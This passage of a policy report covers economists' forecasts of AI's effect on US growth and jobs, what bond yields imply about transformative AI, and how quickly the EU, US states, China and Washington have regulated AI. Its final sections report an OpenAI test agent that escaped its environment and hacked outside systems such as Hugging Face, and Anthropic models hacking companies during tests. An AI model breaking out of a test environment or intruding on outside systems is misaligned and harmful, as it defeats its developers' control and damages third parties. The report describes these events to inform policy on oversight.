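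Within three months, Daniel Kokotajlo, who had the shortest timelines in the group, went from giving even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 to expecting one in 2027. A parliament that needs years to pass a law cannot keep up with forecasts that change this quickly, so it can only prepare for a range of dates.

Timelines for advanced AI vary widely. OpenAI aims to build an AI researcher by March 2028, The Indian Express reports. At the slow end, a survey of 2,778 AI researchers published in 2024 gave a median date of 2047 for AI that outperforms people at all tasks (cited in Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*). The dates differ partly because they refer to different milestones, and AI could do AI research long before it could do everything. The survey also predates most of the progress described above.

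AI could reach these milestones early without causing early economic upheaval. In October 2025, users of the forecasting site Metaculus expected AI's abilities to improve rapidly while economic trends stayed fairly flat. Economists expect much the same.

### The survey by Karger and colleagues

Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the general public. The AI experts consisted of 27 people from AI companies and 25 who work on AI policy. Superforecasters are people with an exceptional record in forecasting competitions. All the groups forecast the American economy in 2030 and 2050. They gave their overall expectations and also their forecasts under three scenarios for what AI can do by 2030:

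- **Slow:** AI is a capable assistant. It can write a literature review as well as a good doctoral student, and do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day.
- **Moderate:** AI can do almost all freelance programming jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere that people can.
- **Rapid:** AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks. It outperforms every freelance programmer and paralegal, completes years of research in months or even days, and controls robots that can help in any home or factory.

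An ability counted only if AI could match the cost and reliability of a person today. Respondents had to judge for themselves how widely people would use it.

Economists gave the slow scenario an average probability of 39%, the moderate one 47% and the rapid one 14%. Superforecasters gave the rapid scenario 13% and the public gave it 18%. The table shows the economists' median forecasts, first overall and then assuming rapid progress.

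| US measure | Latest | 2030 | 2030, rapid | 2050 | 2050, rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual GDP growth (five-year average) | 2.4% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| Labour force participation | 62.6% | 61.0% | 59.1% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| Wealth owned by the richest 10% of households | 71.2% | 73.2% | 75.0% | 75.0% | 80.0% |
| Workers' share of economic output | 55.5% | 54.3% | 52.0% | 50.0% | 45.0% |

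Labour force participation is the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one. Its expected decline is only partly due to AI, because the population is also ageing. Economists expect participation in 2050 to be 59.2% under the slow scenario and 55% under the rapid one. With about 270 million American adults, the difference of 4.2 points is roughly 11 million people, which Karger and colleagues round to 10 million.

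AI experts expected larger effects. Their median growth forecast for 2050 under rapid AI progress was 5.3%, compared with 4.0% for superforecasters and 4.5% for the public. No group forecast growth close to about 30% a year, the tenfold acceleration that one definition of transformative AI requires. Most of the forecasts for rapid progress have precedents in American history. Growth averaged about 4% between 1951 and 1973. The richest tenth last owned 80% of the country's wealth in 1939, according to *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey.

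Economists forecast that machines able to outperform people at most tasks would add only about one percentage point to growth, which seems low at first. The 2030 figure is low partly because it averages growth over 2025 to 2029, while the scenarios describe AI at the end of 2030, so much of the new ability might arrive too late to count. But timing can't explain the 2050 forecast, which is still only 3.5% even though firms would have had almost two decades to use the technology.

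The economists' most common reason was slow and uneven adoption. They also mentioned shortages of energy and chips, trade wars and falling immigration. Some thought rapid progress might itself damage growth, for example by causing unrest or leading many people to stop working.

These answers deserve some caution. Only 147 of the 4,866 experts whom Karger and colleagues contacted completed the survey, or about 3%, and some of those later failed to meet the inclusion criteria. The economists were younger and more often European than the profession the survey meant to represent, and only two came from the group of Nobel laureates and other well-known economists. Reweighting for experience and region made little difference. The survey also displayed past economic data prominently, which may have pulled the forecasts towards historical trends. Respondents earned an hourly fee and could win prizes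 for good explanations, so unlike investors, they did not lose money if their forecasts were wrong.

### Why economists disagree about growth

Economists might disagree about future growth mainly because they disagree about how capable AI will become. Karger and colleagues tested this by splitting the variance of the forecasts (how spread out they are) into parts.

About 84% of the variance in growth forecasts for 2030 came from forecasters' own uncertainty, not from disagreement between them. For example, an economist might expect growth of 2.5% but not be surprised by 1% or 4%. Different views about growth within the same AI scenario accounted for 16.1% of the variance, and disagreement over the scenarios' likelihood accounted for only 0.3%.

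Other figures from the survey show why the last number is so small. A quarter of the economists gave rapid progress a probability of 6.7% or less, and a quarter gave it 20% or more. If rapid progress adds one percentage point to growth, increasing its probability from 6.7% to 20% raises the overall forecast by only 0.13 points. But when the economists assumed that rapid progress would happen, the middle half of their growth forecasts ran from 2.9% to 4.5%, a range of 1.6 points.

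The experts disagreed even more about work. Differing views about what would happen within a given scenario accounted for almost 40% of the variance in their forecasts of labour force participation in 2050, while differing views about how likely each scenario was accounted for 0.2%.

A second survey gives this finding some support. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which asks experts for forecasts over three years, put similar questions to its members in February 2026. They thought rapid progress was more likely than the main survey's respondents did, but their economic forecasts were almost the same.

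The scenarios are broad, though, so when two respondents both assume rapid progress, one might imagine AI that barely meets the description and the other AI far beyond it. Some of their apparent disagreement about economics would then be about what AI could do. Karger and colleagues think this effect is small, because respondents' written explanations mostly described similar abilities. They also acknowledge that the survey may not represent people with the most extreme expectations, such as those who expect AI to improve itself within a year or two.

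Jones, Sacher and colleagues (2026), in a working paper for the Anthropic Institute, show that AI's economic effects depend heavily on whether it takes over work. They illustrate their economic model with three scenarios. In the modest one, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth by 2030 and a tenth of a percentage point to unemployment. In the extreme one, AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, and growth reaches 15% a year. The economists in the survey expected far less use. Even with rapid progress, their median forecast was that generative AI would assist with 24% of working hours in 2030, and assisting with an hour of work means doing much less than all of it.

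A finance ministry would learn more about growth from what firms delegate to AI than from the next benchmark scores, but only if the economists are right that even very capable AI takes a long time to change the economy.

### Official baselines

Governments plan around a baseline, a central projection of growth, jobs and revenue. Karger and colleagues compared the economists' growth forecast of 2.5% for 2025–2029 with nine baselines from public bodies and private forecasters. Eight were between 1.9% and 2.1%, including those of the International Monetary Fund, the Federal Reserve and the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which makes budget projections for the US Congress. The ninth, from the White House's Office of Management and Budget, was 2.8%, higher than the economists' forecast.

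The gap is wider in the long run. The economists' median for 2045–2049 was again 2.5%, while the CBO projected 1.3% and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) projected 1.6%. Both projections, which Karger and colleagues use for comparison, are below the 1.7% their abstract gives as the typical long-run baseline.

Half a percentage point is a modest difference, which would make the economy about 2.5% larger after five years. The information technology boom of the late 1990s added about 0.65 points a year to total factor productivity, which is output relative to the labour and capital used. The economists' forecasts imply that AI will add roughly half as much by 2030. The difference accumulates, however, and an economy that grew by 2.5% a year throughout would be about a fifth larger in 2050 than one that grew by 2.0% until 2030 and 1.7% afterwards.

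The typical medium-run baseline of 2.0% matches the growth economists expect if AI progress is slow, a scenario to which they give a probability of only 39%. This does not necessarily mean that officials are planning for slow progress, because a growth baseline includes everything that affects the economy. A budget office could expect moderate AI progress and still arrive at 2.0% if it was more pessimistic than the economists about immigration, trade or ageing.

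AI would affect productivity more directly. The CBO projects that total factor productivity will grow by an average of 0.82% a year between 2025 and 2029 and by 1.1% a year in the late 2040s. The economists expect 1.2% and 1.5% for the same periods, or 2.0% and 2.5% if AI progresses rapidly. The CBO's near-term figure is slightly below the recent rate of 0.97%, so the office does not expect total factor productivity growth to speed up before 2030, whatever it assumes about AI.

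Estimates of AI's separate contribution vary far more than the baselines do. Alexander Arnon's study with the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a university model of the American economy and budget, projects that AI will make GDP 1.5% larger by 2035. The OECD estimates that AI could add between 0.4 and 1.3 percentage points to yearly growth in labour productivity over ten years in the countries most exposed to it, which would raise output per worker by between 4% and 14% by the end of that period. The top of the OECD's range is about nine times the Penn Wharton figure, although one measures output per worker and the other GDP. Most of the variation comes from different views about how many tasks AI can profitably take over and how quickly firms adopt it.

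Projections of labour force participation differ more than the growth baselines do. The CBO expects participation to average 62.1% in 2046–2050, almost the same as today, while the economists' median for 2050 is 58.3%. The difference of 3.8 points would amount to about 10 million people in today's population, but AI explains only part of it. Even in the slow scenario, where AI makes little progress, economists expect 59.2%, which is 2.9 points below the CBO's projection. That remaining gap, about three-quarters of the total, must come mainly from different views about ageing, immigration and other trends.

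The baselines in these comparisons date from 2025 and early 2026, and the survey ended months before METR's report on Anthropic. The officials or the economists might give different answers now.

### Outcomes that a baseline leaves out

The economists' growth forecasts hide rapid progress almost as well as the official baselines do. Their medians for 2030 were 2.0% with slow progress, 2.6% with moderate progress and 3.3% with rapid progress. If these are weighted by the average probabilities, the result is

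0.386 × 2.0 + 0.474 × 2.6 + 0.140 × 3.3 ≈ 2.5%.

Without the rapid scenario, the same calculation gives about 2.3%, so a one-in-seven chance of machines that outperform people at most tasks adds less than 0.2 percentage points to the forecast. Someone who saw only the final figure would not guess that it included this possibility.

The rapid scenario has a larger effect on the uncertainty. For 2050, economists' median 10th and 90th percentile forecasts of growth were 1.0% and 7.0%. When Karger and colleagues combined the economists' individual distributions for the rapid scenario, about 14% of the probability lay below a labor force participation rate of 45%. Since rapid progress has a probability of 14%, the chance of reaching such a low rate in this way is about 2% (0.14 × 0.14). With today's population, a fall from 62% to 45% would mean 46 million fewer people working or looking for work.

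Including that possibility would lower an average forecast by only about a third of a percentage point (0.02 × 17). A more accurate average would hardly help here, as with the treasury that might lose much of its wage tax.

A government that depends on taxing work could collect more revenue under rapid AI progress, even if workers receive a smaller share of GDP. On the economists' medians, American GDP in 2050 would be $54.7 trillion with rapid progress and $43.7 trillion in their overall forecast. Workers would receive 45% of the larger total, or $24.6 trillion, compared with 50% of the smaller one, or $21.9 trillion. Their total earnings would therefore be about an eighth higher with rapid progress, even though fewer people worked. But earnings could fall if workers' share shrank without the extra growth. AI experts expect workers to receive 40% of GDP with rapid progress. If workers received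 that share of $43.7 trillion, they would earn $17.5 trillion, a fifth less than in the overall forecast. A plan for rapid AI therefore has to cover both higher and lower tax revenue.

The result also depends on how extreme the worst and best cases are. Suppose a budget office gave a 5% chance to the extreme scenario of Jones and colleagues, with growth of 15% in 2030, and expected 2.3% otherwise. This would add about 0.6 percentage points to expected growth in 2030, more than four times the effect of the economists' rapid scenario. An office can reasonably reject the 5%, since Jones and colleagues offer the scenario as an illustration. But the choice between 5%, 1% and zero matters more to its average forecast than most of the arguments about when AI will match a human programmer.

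Economists' median growth forecasts differ slightly from those of most official forecasters. The larger gap is between a single central projection and the range of outcomes that economists consider possible. An office with a 2% baseline may still have considered that range, because it could publish a separate scenario for rapid AI progress or prepare for one without publishing it. Ordinary alternative scenarios are no substitute for a rapid-AI scenario. Those that Karger and colleagues mention are Deloitte's general upside and downside cases and the OECD's scenarios for the energy transition. A useful rapid-AI scenario would estimate tax receipts and benefit payments if labour force participation fell towards 45%, with and without faster growth.

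Economists may have trouble with unlikely outcomes too. Of six policies in the survey, they most supported retraining for displaced workers, at 72%. Only 14% supported a government job guarantee, compared with 57% of the public. Respondents answered without assuming any particular scenario. When economists considered rapid AI progress, several doubted that retraining could keep up with automation, because AI might learn new work faster than the workers did.

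## Whether financial markets expect transformative AI

Investors have more at stake than survey respondents do, so if they do not expect AI to change the economy radically, a finance ministry has some reason not to expect it either. Economists looking for such expectations in market prices have focused on long-term real interest rates, the yearly returns lenders get after inflation. These rates depend on how much people throughout the economy want to save and borrow, whereas a share price mainly concerns one company.

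### How growth or extinction would raise interest rates

*Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) argues that interest rates should rise if people expect AI either to make them much richer or to cause human extinction. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save now and may even want to borrow, while those who expect humanity to be extinct by then have no reason to save for later. In both cases people save less, so borrowers have to offer higher returns to attract lenders.

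The simplest version of the argument uses a formula called the Ramsey rule:

*r* = *ρ* + *γg*

- *r* is the real interest rate.
- *ρ* is the rate at which people discount the future regardless of how rich they will be, partly because they may not live to see it.
- *g* is the yearly growth of consumption.
- *γ* measures how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer. If *γ* is 1, someone who becomes twice as rich values an extra dollar half as much.

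If *ρ* is 1% and *γ* is 1, expected growth of 2% gives an interest rate of 3%, and growth of 10% gives 11%. Growth of 30%, which Chow and colleagues use as their benchmark for transformative AI, gives 31%. Economists usually put *γ* between 0.5 and 5. If *γ* is 2, growth of 10% gives a rate of 21%.

A yearly risk of extinction raises *ρ* by almost the same amount. If growth stays at 2% but people see a 4% chance of extinction each year, *ρ* rises from 1% to about 5% and the interest rate from 3% to about 7%. A high interest rate could therefore mean that investors expect either a boom or a catastrophe.

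Chow and colleagues also checked whether growth and real rates move together in practice. In the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, higher yields on inflation-linked bonds tended to come before faster growth. Survey forecasts from a larger group of countries showed a similar relationship. Earlier research had often found a weak link or none, and they attribute this partly to crude estimates of expected inflation. Their evidence is reasonable for ordinary differences in growth, but it includes no growth rates close to 30% a year.

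When Chow and colleagues first made the argument in January 2023, real interest rates over 30 to 50 years were low, so they concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly wrong. But investors could also give transformative AI a modest probability, which would barely affect interest rates.

Take a bond that makes a single payment in 30 years and normally yields 3%. Suppose there is a 10% chance that, by then, AI has either killed everyone or made people so rich that the payment is worth practically nothing to them. Otherwise nothing changes. The bond is now worth 90% of what it was, and its yield needs to rise by only

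−ln(0.9) ÷ 30 ≈ 0.0035,

or 0.35 percentage points. A bigger boom or a higher *γ* would make no difference, because the payment cannot be worth less than nothing. A 50% chance would add about 2.3 points. So it would be hard to miss if investors thought transformative AI as likely as not, but a one-in-ten chance could easily disappear among the other things that move bond yields.

### Real yields in late 2026

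The yields on TIPS, US government bonds whose payments rise with consumer prices, are a fairly direct measure of real interest rates. On 23 November 2026, TIPS yielded 2.58% over five years, 2.78% over ten and 3.19% over thirty, according to *US-Anleihen* (2026), an article on the German financial site aktiencheck.de. The 30-year yield was −0.6% at the end of 2021 (Richter, *30-Year Treasury Yield still 5.06%, 30-Year TIPS Yield Highest since 2010 Reintroduction*, 2026). An auction of ten-year TIPS on 19 November produced the highest real yield since July 2002, 2.903% according to *US-Inflationsanleihen* (2026).

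A 30-year yield of 3.19% is close to the formula's 3% for ordinary growth. The match is weak evidence, since a different *γ* would give a different figure. The yield's rise of almost four percentage points in five years is more interesting, because growing confidence in AI could in principle explain it.

Real yields may have risen for many other reasons. The 2021 yield was unusually low because the Federal Reserve had been buying bonds, including a large share of the small TIPS market. Richter attributes the more recent rise to fears of inflation and the amount of new government debt. Expected changes in the Federal Reserve's interest rate can also move real yields quickly. In the second week of November, US inflation exceeded forecasts for the third month in a row and officials talked of raising rates, according to Asianet Newsable's *The Weekly Spread* (2026). Another *US-Anleihen* article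 reports that the ten-year real yield rose from 2.66% to 2.91% in four trading days, while expected inflation stayed near 2.2%. That quarter-point rise is most of what a 10% chance of transformative AI would add to the 30-year yield in the example.

Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) tried to separate these causes in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r∗?* They studied the natural rate, which is the real short-term interest rate that would prevail once temporary shocks had passed. By many estimates, it has risen by about one percentage point since 2020. They took four daily estimates of the rate based on bond prices and added up the changes in three-day windows around different kinds of news. The estimates fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 percentage points around AI model releases. News about government budgets accounted for about a fifth of the overall rise, and Federal Reserve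 meetings accounted for none of it.

Christensen and Rudebusch call the rise a puzzle and warn that the sample is short. Investors also learn about AI on days without a model release. Still, if optimism about AI were raising real rates, one would expect them to rise around AI news, but they fell.

### Bond yields around AI model releases

The best-known study of this kind is *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025, updated July 2026). It examines US government bond yields around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Yields on some bonds fell by more than 0.1 percentage points on average and remained lower six weeks later. The fall tended to start before the release, perhaps because some outside experts had early access.

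Many other things affected the economy in those years, so Andrews and Farboodi compared the result with 5,000 sets of randomly chosen dates. They also corrected for having tested many bonds. In a window of 15 trading days on each side of a release, chance would produce such a large change about 4% of the time. In a window of 30 days the figure was 13%, which is too high to rule out chance by the usual standard.

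Andrews and Farboodi then checked how each release had changed forecasts on Metaculus. The median predicted date for general AI moved closer after 17 releases and further away after 13. The fall in yields was concentrated around the 17, where it was statistically significant in both windows. Yields did not rise around the other 13. They suggest that even those releases were mildly good news about AI in general, because the forecast probability of human-level AI by 2040 hardly ever fell.

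According to the Ramsey rule, faster progress should have raised yields. To explain a fall in yields in a simple model with a *γ* of 2, the average release would have to reduce expected growth by 0.049 percentage points a year, or reduce the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or limitless abundance, by 0.098 points. Either change lowers *r* by about a tenth of a point (2 × 0.049 = 0.098). Over 30 releases, expected growth would fall by almost 1.5 points a year. Investors seem unlikely to have become that much gloomier about growth while AI was improving rapidly, and Andrews and Farboodi look for other explanations.

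### Why good news about AI might lower interest rates

The growth rate in the formula is for the whole economy, but the people who buy safe bonds may expect their own consumption to grow at a different rate. Suppose the economy will grow by 10% a year, with the gains going to owners of AI companies. Ordinary savers expect AI to take their work, so that their consumption falls by 1% a year. If these savers set the price of bonds, the real interest rate is 1% − 1% = 0%, rather than 11%.

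A 2026 paper by the economist Caleb Maresca, quoted by the newsletter Blockworks, models an economy in which growth rises from 2% to 11% while the interest rate on safe bonds falls almost to zero. In *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), he had argued that people would race to buy a share of future AI income, which would push rates up before transformative AI arrived. Both models are coherent, so whether rates rise or fall depends on who expects to gain and what they can invest in.

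Gains to the rich could also lower interest rates without making anyone else poorer, because wealthy households save more of their income and put some of those savings into government bonds. *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* (Kung, Lustig and Paron, 2026) proposes instead that faster growth would make it easier for the US government to repay its debts, so investors would accept a lower yield. If so, the price of insurance against a US government default should fall when AI companies release better models. Andrews and Farboodi found no clear pattern of that kind.

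Uncertainty can lower rates too, because people who don't know whether AI will make them rich or poor may save in case they end up poor. Chow and colleagues account for this precautionary saving by subtracting ½*γ*² times the variance of growth. With a *γ* of 2 and a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the interest rate would be 2 points lower (½ × 4 × 0.01 = 0.02), enough to offset the effect of an extra percentage point of expected growth. PIMCO, which manages bonds and so has an interest in the forecast, suggests in *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates* that precautionary saving may hold rates down for years. Andrews and Farboodi estimated that changes in uncertainty had very little effect on rates around AI model releases, at least in their simple model.

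A follow-up, *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025), found that yields fell around releases of models that only their developers could run, but rose around releases of models with public weights. This would fit the idea that yields depend partly on how the gains from AI are distributed, since public models may spread them more widely, but about thirty releases are too few to support a very detailed theory.

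Growth may not affect saving in the way the formula assumes. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objected that economic growth is not a single thing, and Chow and colleagues accept one version of this point. If AI keeps introducing desirable new goods, such as treatments for ageing, money could remain as valuable to people after they become rich, and they would still want to save.

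Central bankers disagree as well. Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, has argued that AI will increase investment and reduce saving, and has slightly raised his estimate of the natural rate of interest because of higher productivity. Kevin Warsh, the Federal Reserve's chair, expects AI to lower costs and inflation. Christensen and Rudebusch take this to imply a lower natural rate.

### Share prices and data centres

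Investors in AI companies seem much more excited than bond investors, but a high share price requires only high profits for that company. An AI developer could earn those profits by taking customers from other software firms or by selling employers a cheaper substitute for staff, without making the whole economy grow much faster.

Transformative AI would not necessarily raise share prices. Faster growth would increase future profits, but higher interest rates would make those profits worth less today, and human extinction would make shares worthless. In Andrews and Farboodi's study, neither the S&P 500 index of large American companies nor the shares of the chipmaker Nvidia moved clearly around AI model releases.

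Spending on data centres is stronger evidence of what company heads believe, because the money is hard to recover if they are wrong. Wachter and Wachter (2026) report in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* that the five largest American technology firms invested $380 billion in 2025, and that forecasts for 2026 were roughly double that. They argue that the firms risk bankruptcy unless profits grow to match, and infer from the investment that expected economic growth is high, though with a lot of uncertainty.

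The investment could also pay off if AI's effects are less dramatic. If the firms kept spending $760 billion a year on equipment that lasts five years and wanted a 10% return, they would need about $1 trillion a year after running costs, or a little over 3% of a $30 trillion economy. That is an enormous amount for five companies to earn, but some of it would come from abroad and some from customers who now buy other products. Even if all of it were new American output, it would amount to a few years of somewhat faster growth, which is much less than a new Industrial Revolution would bring.

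In *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), a Mercatus Center podcast recorded in March, Halperin said that something like the late 1990s was quite plausible, with AI companies growing fast but no explosion in GDP. He added that these companies' borrowing was probably already pushing up interest rates. If he is right, some of the rise in real yields reflects investment in data centres, whether or not lenders expect transformative AI.

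### Whether investors would correct a mistaken price

Even if a few investors were certain that transformative AI was near, they might have little effect on a market with $31.8 trillion of US government debt. They could profit by betting against long-term bonds, since a 30-year bond with a single final payment would lose 58% of its value if its yield rose from 3% to 6%. But they would benefit only if other investors came to share their view while money still mattered. Their winnings would be useless after human extinction and of little use in a world of limitless wealth. They may prefer to buy shares in AI companies, which would not correct bond prices.

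Bond investors can also be wrong. Richter reports that 30-year US government bonds bought in August 2020 at a yield of 1.406% were worth about 48 cents on the dollar by July 2026. The buyers had badly misjudged inflation and interest rates over the next few years, which are much more familiar subjects than transformative AI.

### How much an official should conclude

Real yields in late 2026 are decent evidence that investors as a group do not confidently expect 30% growth, or human extinction, within the next two or three decades. This is a reason to be more sceptical of claims that either is almost certain to happen soon. The evidence is not conclusive, because worried savers could dominate the bond market and keep rates low even if investors expected rapid growth.

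The evidence is much weaker for anything less extreme. Halperin himself says that even growth of 5%, about twice the recent rate, would be hard to detect in interest rates. A 10% chance of transformative AI would be even harder to detect, so a treasury cannot use bond yields to justify leaving that chance out of its plans. Yields are also a poor guide to cyberattacks or job losses, which can do serious harm without changing the outlook for the whole economy.

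A treasury should also consider how its borrowing costs would change if investors came to expect transformative AI. On $31.8 trillion of debt, each extra percentage point of interest would eventually cost the US government about $318 billion a year. The higher payments might begin before faster growth brought in more tax, and if investors feared catastrophe rather than expecting a boom, the extra tax might never come. A budget scenario for rapid AI progress therefore needs to include higher interest payments as well as changes in tax receipts and benefits.

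## How fast governments have acted

Governments can revise their budgets every year, but a law has to suit AI as it exists when the law takes effect, which can be years after it was proposed. The European Union's AI Act has had the longest such delay. The European Commission proposed it before ChatGPT was released, and parts of it still do not apply.

### Sixty-three months for the EU's AI Act

| Step | Date | Months after the proposal |
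|---|---|---|
| Commission proposes the Act | April 2021 | 0 |
| Parliament and member governments agree on a text | December 2023 | 32 |
| Act enters into force | August 2024 | 39 |
| Bans on a few practices, such as social scoring, apply | February 2025 | 45 |
| Duties for developers of general-purpose models apply | August 2025 | 51 |
| Commission can enforce those duties | August 2026 | 63 |
| Duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring, apply | December 2027 | 79 |
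| Duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, apply | August 2028 | 87 |

EU lawmakers set the last two dates in 2026, when they postponed the duties for high-risk uses from August 2026 and those for regulated products from August 2027. They did so largely because the technical standards that companies were supposed to follow were not ready.

Political argument took up only about half of the first 63 months. Formal votes and publication took about seven months, and legislators deliberately gave companies and regulators the last 24 to prepare. A parliament could have shortened that preparation time by changing a date, but nobody could have ordered 27 governments to agree sooner.

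Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents from the developer of a general-purpose model, test the model, fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, and order it to restrict or withdraw the model. Developers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

If the length of the tasks AI can complete doubles every seven months, the slower of the rates that the UN panel cited, 63 months contain nine doublings:

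63 ÷ 7 = 9, and 2⁹ = 512.

If an AI system could complete a one-minute task when the Commission published its proposal, its successor would be able to complete eight and a half hours of work when enforcement began.

Doublings are useful for comparing delays with one another, but they are a poor measure of how much harm occurs in the meantime, because task length does not measure AI's effect on society. Nine doublings therefore do not make the Act 512 times out of date. Nine doublings would also take a system from one-second tasks to tasks of eight and a half minutes, which would change few jobs. A single doubling might matter far more if it made a model good enough to break into a hospital's computers.

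### Shorter delays in the states and China

American states have moved much faster than the EU, mainly because their laws require less. California legislators introduced the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act in January 2025, a few months after the governor vetoed a stronger bill, and the act took effect a year later. New York's RAISE Act, introduced in March 2025, takes effect in January 2027. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*.

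China was faster still. Its internet regulator published draft rules for generative AI in April 2023, and the final version applied from August.

The table converts each delay into growth in task length. Each delay runs from the first published text to the date the law applies or, for the EU, the date of enforcement.

| Law | Months | Growth if task length doubles every seven months | Growth if it doubles every four |
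|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (general-purpose models) | 63 | 512 times | – |
| New York's RAISE Act | 22 | 9 times | 45 times |
| California's transparency law | 12 | 3 times | 8 times |
| China's generative AI rules | 4 | 1.5 times | 2 times |

The EU row has no four-month figure because AI was not improving that quickly in 2021.

China could act in four months because a regulator could issue the rules without a vote in parliament. The rules dealt largely with what chatbots and image generators may show the Chinese public, and the final version was milder than the draft. Their quick adoption therefore does not show that China could regulate a model that hacks.

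UN member states agreed in September 2024 to create a scientific panel on AI with only an advisory role. They settled its terms in August 2025 and received its preliminary report in July 2026, 22 months after the initial agreement.

While the states were legislating, the federal government tried to stop them. In December 2025, President Trump ordered several agencies to identify and challenge "onerous" state AI laws, and told the Commerce Department to develop a policy withholding some broadband funding from states with such laws (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026, *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Governors and legislators from both parties objected.

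The states carried on, with California passing more AI safety laws in autumn 2026. Its governor, Gavin Newsom, then recommended much stronger ones. His plan, which Wiblin describes in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, would let the state order the shutdown of a model in an emergency, place major developers under continuous independent oversight, and cap the computing power that a company lets AI systems use for AI research. The legislature returns on 7 December, and the incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to follow through. Wiblin supports the plan and thinks such measures must be in place within nine months at most, but California's far less demanding transparency law took a year.

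### Washington after Mythos and the July breach

The US federal government's record in 2026 is a useful test of whether visible danger speeds up policy, because the danger became visible twice within four months.

In September 2025, US senators proposed keeping advanced AI systems off the market until they met safety criteria under a Department of Energy testing programme, according to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025). The White House set out different priorities in the legislative framework it published in March 2026. It asked Congress to protect children, electricity bills, intellectual property and free expression, and to teach Americans to use AI, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026).

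In April, Anthropic announced Mythos and its cyber capabilities. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes a "remarkable shift" afterwards, most noticeably among Trump administration officials who had spent months dismissing such risks. By early June, about two months after the announcement, the president had signed an order for federal agencies to review new frontier models, though participation was voluntary for developers. In July, the White House set up Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for security flaws that AI discovers.

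The next shock came during an internal OpenAI test of hacking ability, when an agent running on two of the company's models, one of them an unreleased prototype, escaped its test environment and broke into several outside systems, including the AI platform Hugging Face. According to *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, and OpenAI admitted responsibility on 21 July, saying it had "intentionally not enabled" safeguards during the test. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had hacked three companies during tests that were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding.

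Congress seemed to react almost at once. Senator Mark Warner introduced a bill on testing frontier models the day OpenAI came forward. Two days later, representatives introduced the AI Kill Switch Act and the FRONTIER Act. Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan had developed the FRONTIER Act, which covers auditing and incident reporting.

Most of the FRONTIER Act must have been written before the breach, however, because nobody could write a bill of that length in two days. It came out of the Great American AI Act, which its sponsors had released as a draft on 4 June. *Congress moves at tech pace* calls the seven weeks from draft to bill fast for Congress on any subject. The breach probably did bring the bills attention and sponsors.

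Progress slowed after July. The June draft had been split into 11 bills because a single bill might have had to pass through as many as eight House committees. The bills assigned to the science committee cleared it in July, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The FRONTIER Act, which was with another committee, was still waiting for a hearing. Obernolte called the process "frustratingly slow". The House then left Washington until after the November elections.

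The Senate did no better. In mid-September, its negotiators were working on a draft that would have imposed a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and overridden state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Two weeks later, the talks had stalled (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

The White House again chose a voluntary arrangement. On 29 September, ten weeks after OpenAI's admission, the president and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document. The signatories agreed to four layers of control, which Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) lists:

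- internal controls to monitor models in training and in use, and to stop them from hacking;
- an internal team to check that the controls work and fix them if they don't;
- an independent external auditor;
- an independent committee of the board to oversee the team and the auditor.

The accord leaves open whether these steps should become law "over time". The law firm points out that President Biden obtained voluntary safety commitments from similar companies in 2023. The form of federal policy had barely changed in three years, although a commitment to outside auditors and board committees demands more of companies than a general promise to test.

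On 4 October 2026 the president announced a Super Intelligence Force of senior officials, with 120 days, until about the start of February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities. On 3 December the force met the six companies and agreed on dates. Reuters reported that the companies are to form the internal teams and hire external auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, and that they "will aim" to hold the first board review by 31 January too.

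The accord took three months to get from a promise to an auditor, less time than any of the laws above took, including China's. Moving quickly is easier when nobody has to define a violation or set a penalty for it. The accord could still be useful if the auditors publish their findings, or if a company would be embarrassed to dismiss the auditors.

Visible danger therefore seems to have sped up orders, proposals and promises in Washington. But the heads of several AI companies called for a slowdown in September and an election was approaching, and either could have moved politicians to act without the break-ins. By 4 December, almost eight months after the Mythos announcement, there was still no federal statute on frontier AI. The break-ins did limited damage, and a disaster that killed people might lead Congress to pass a statute much sooner.

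### The November elections and the December bills

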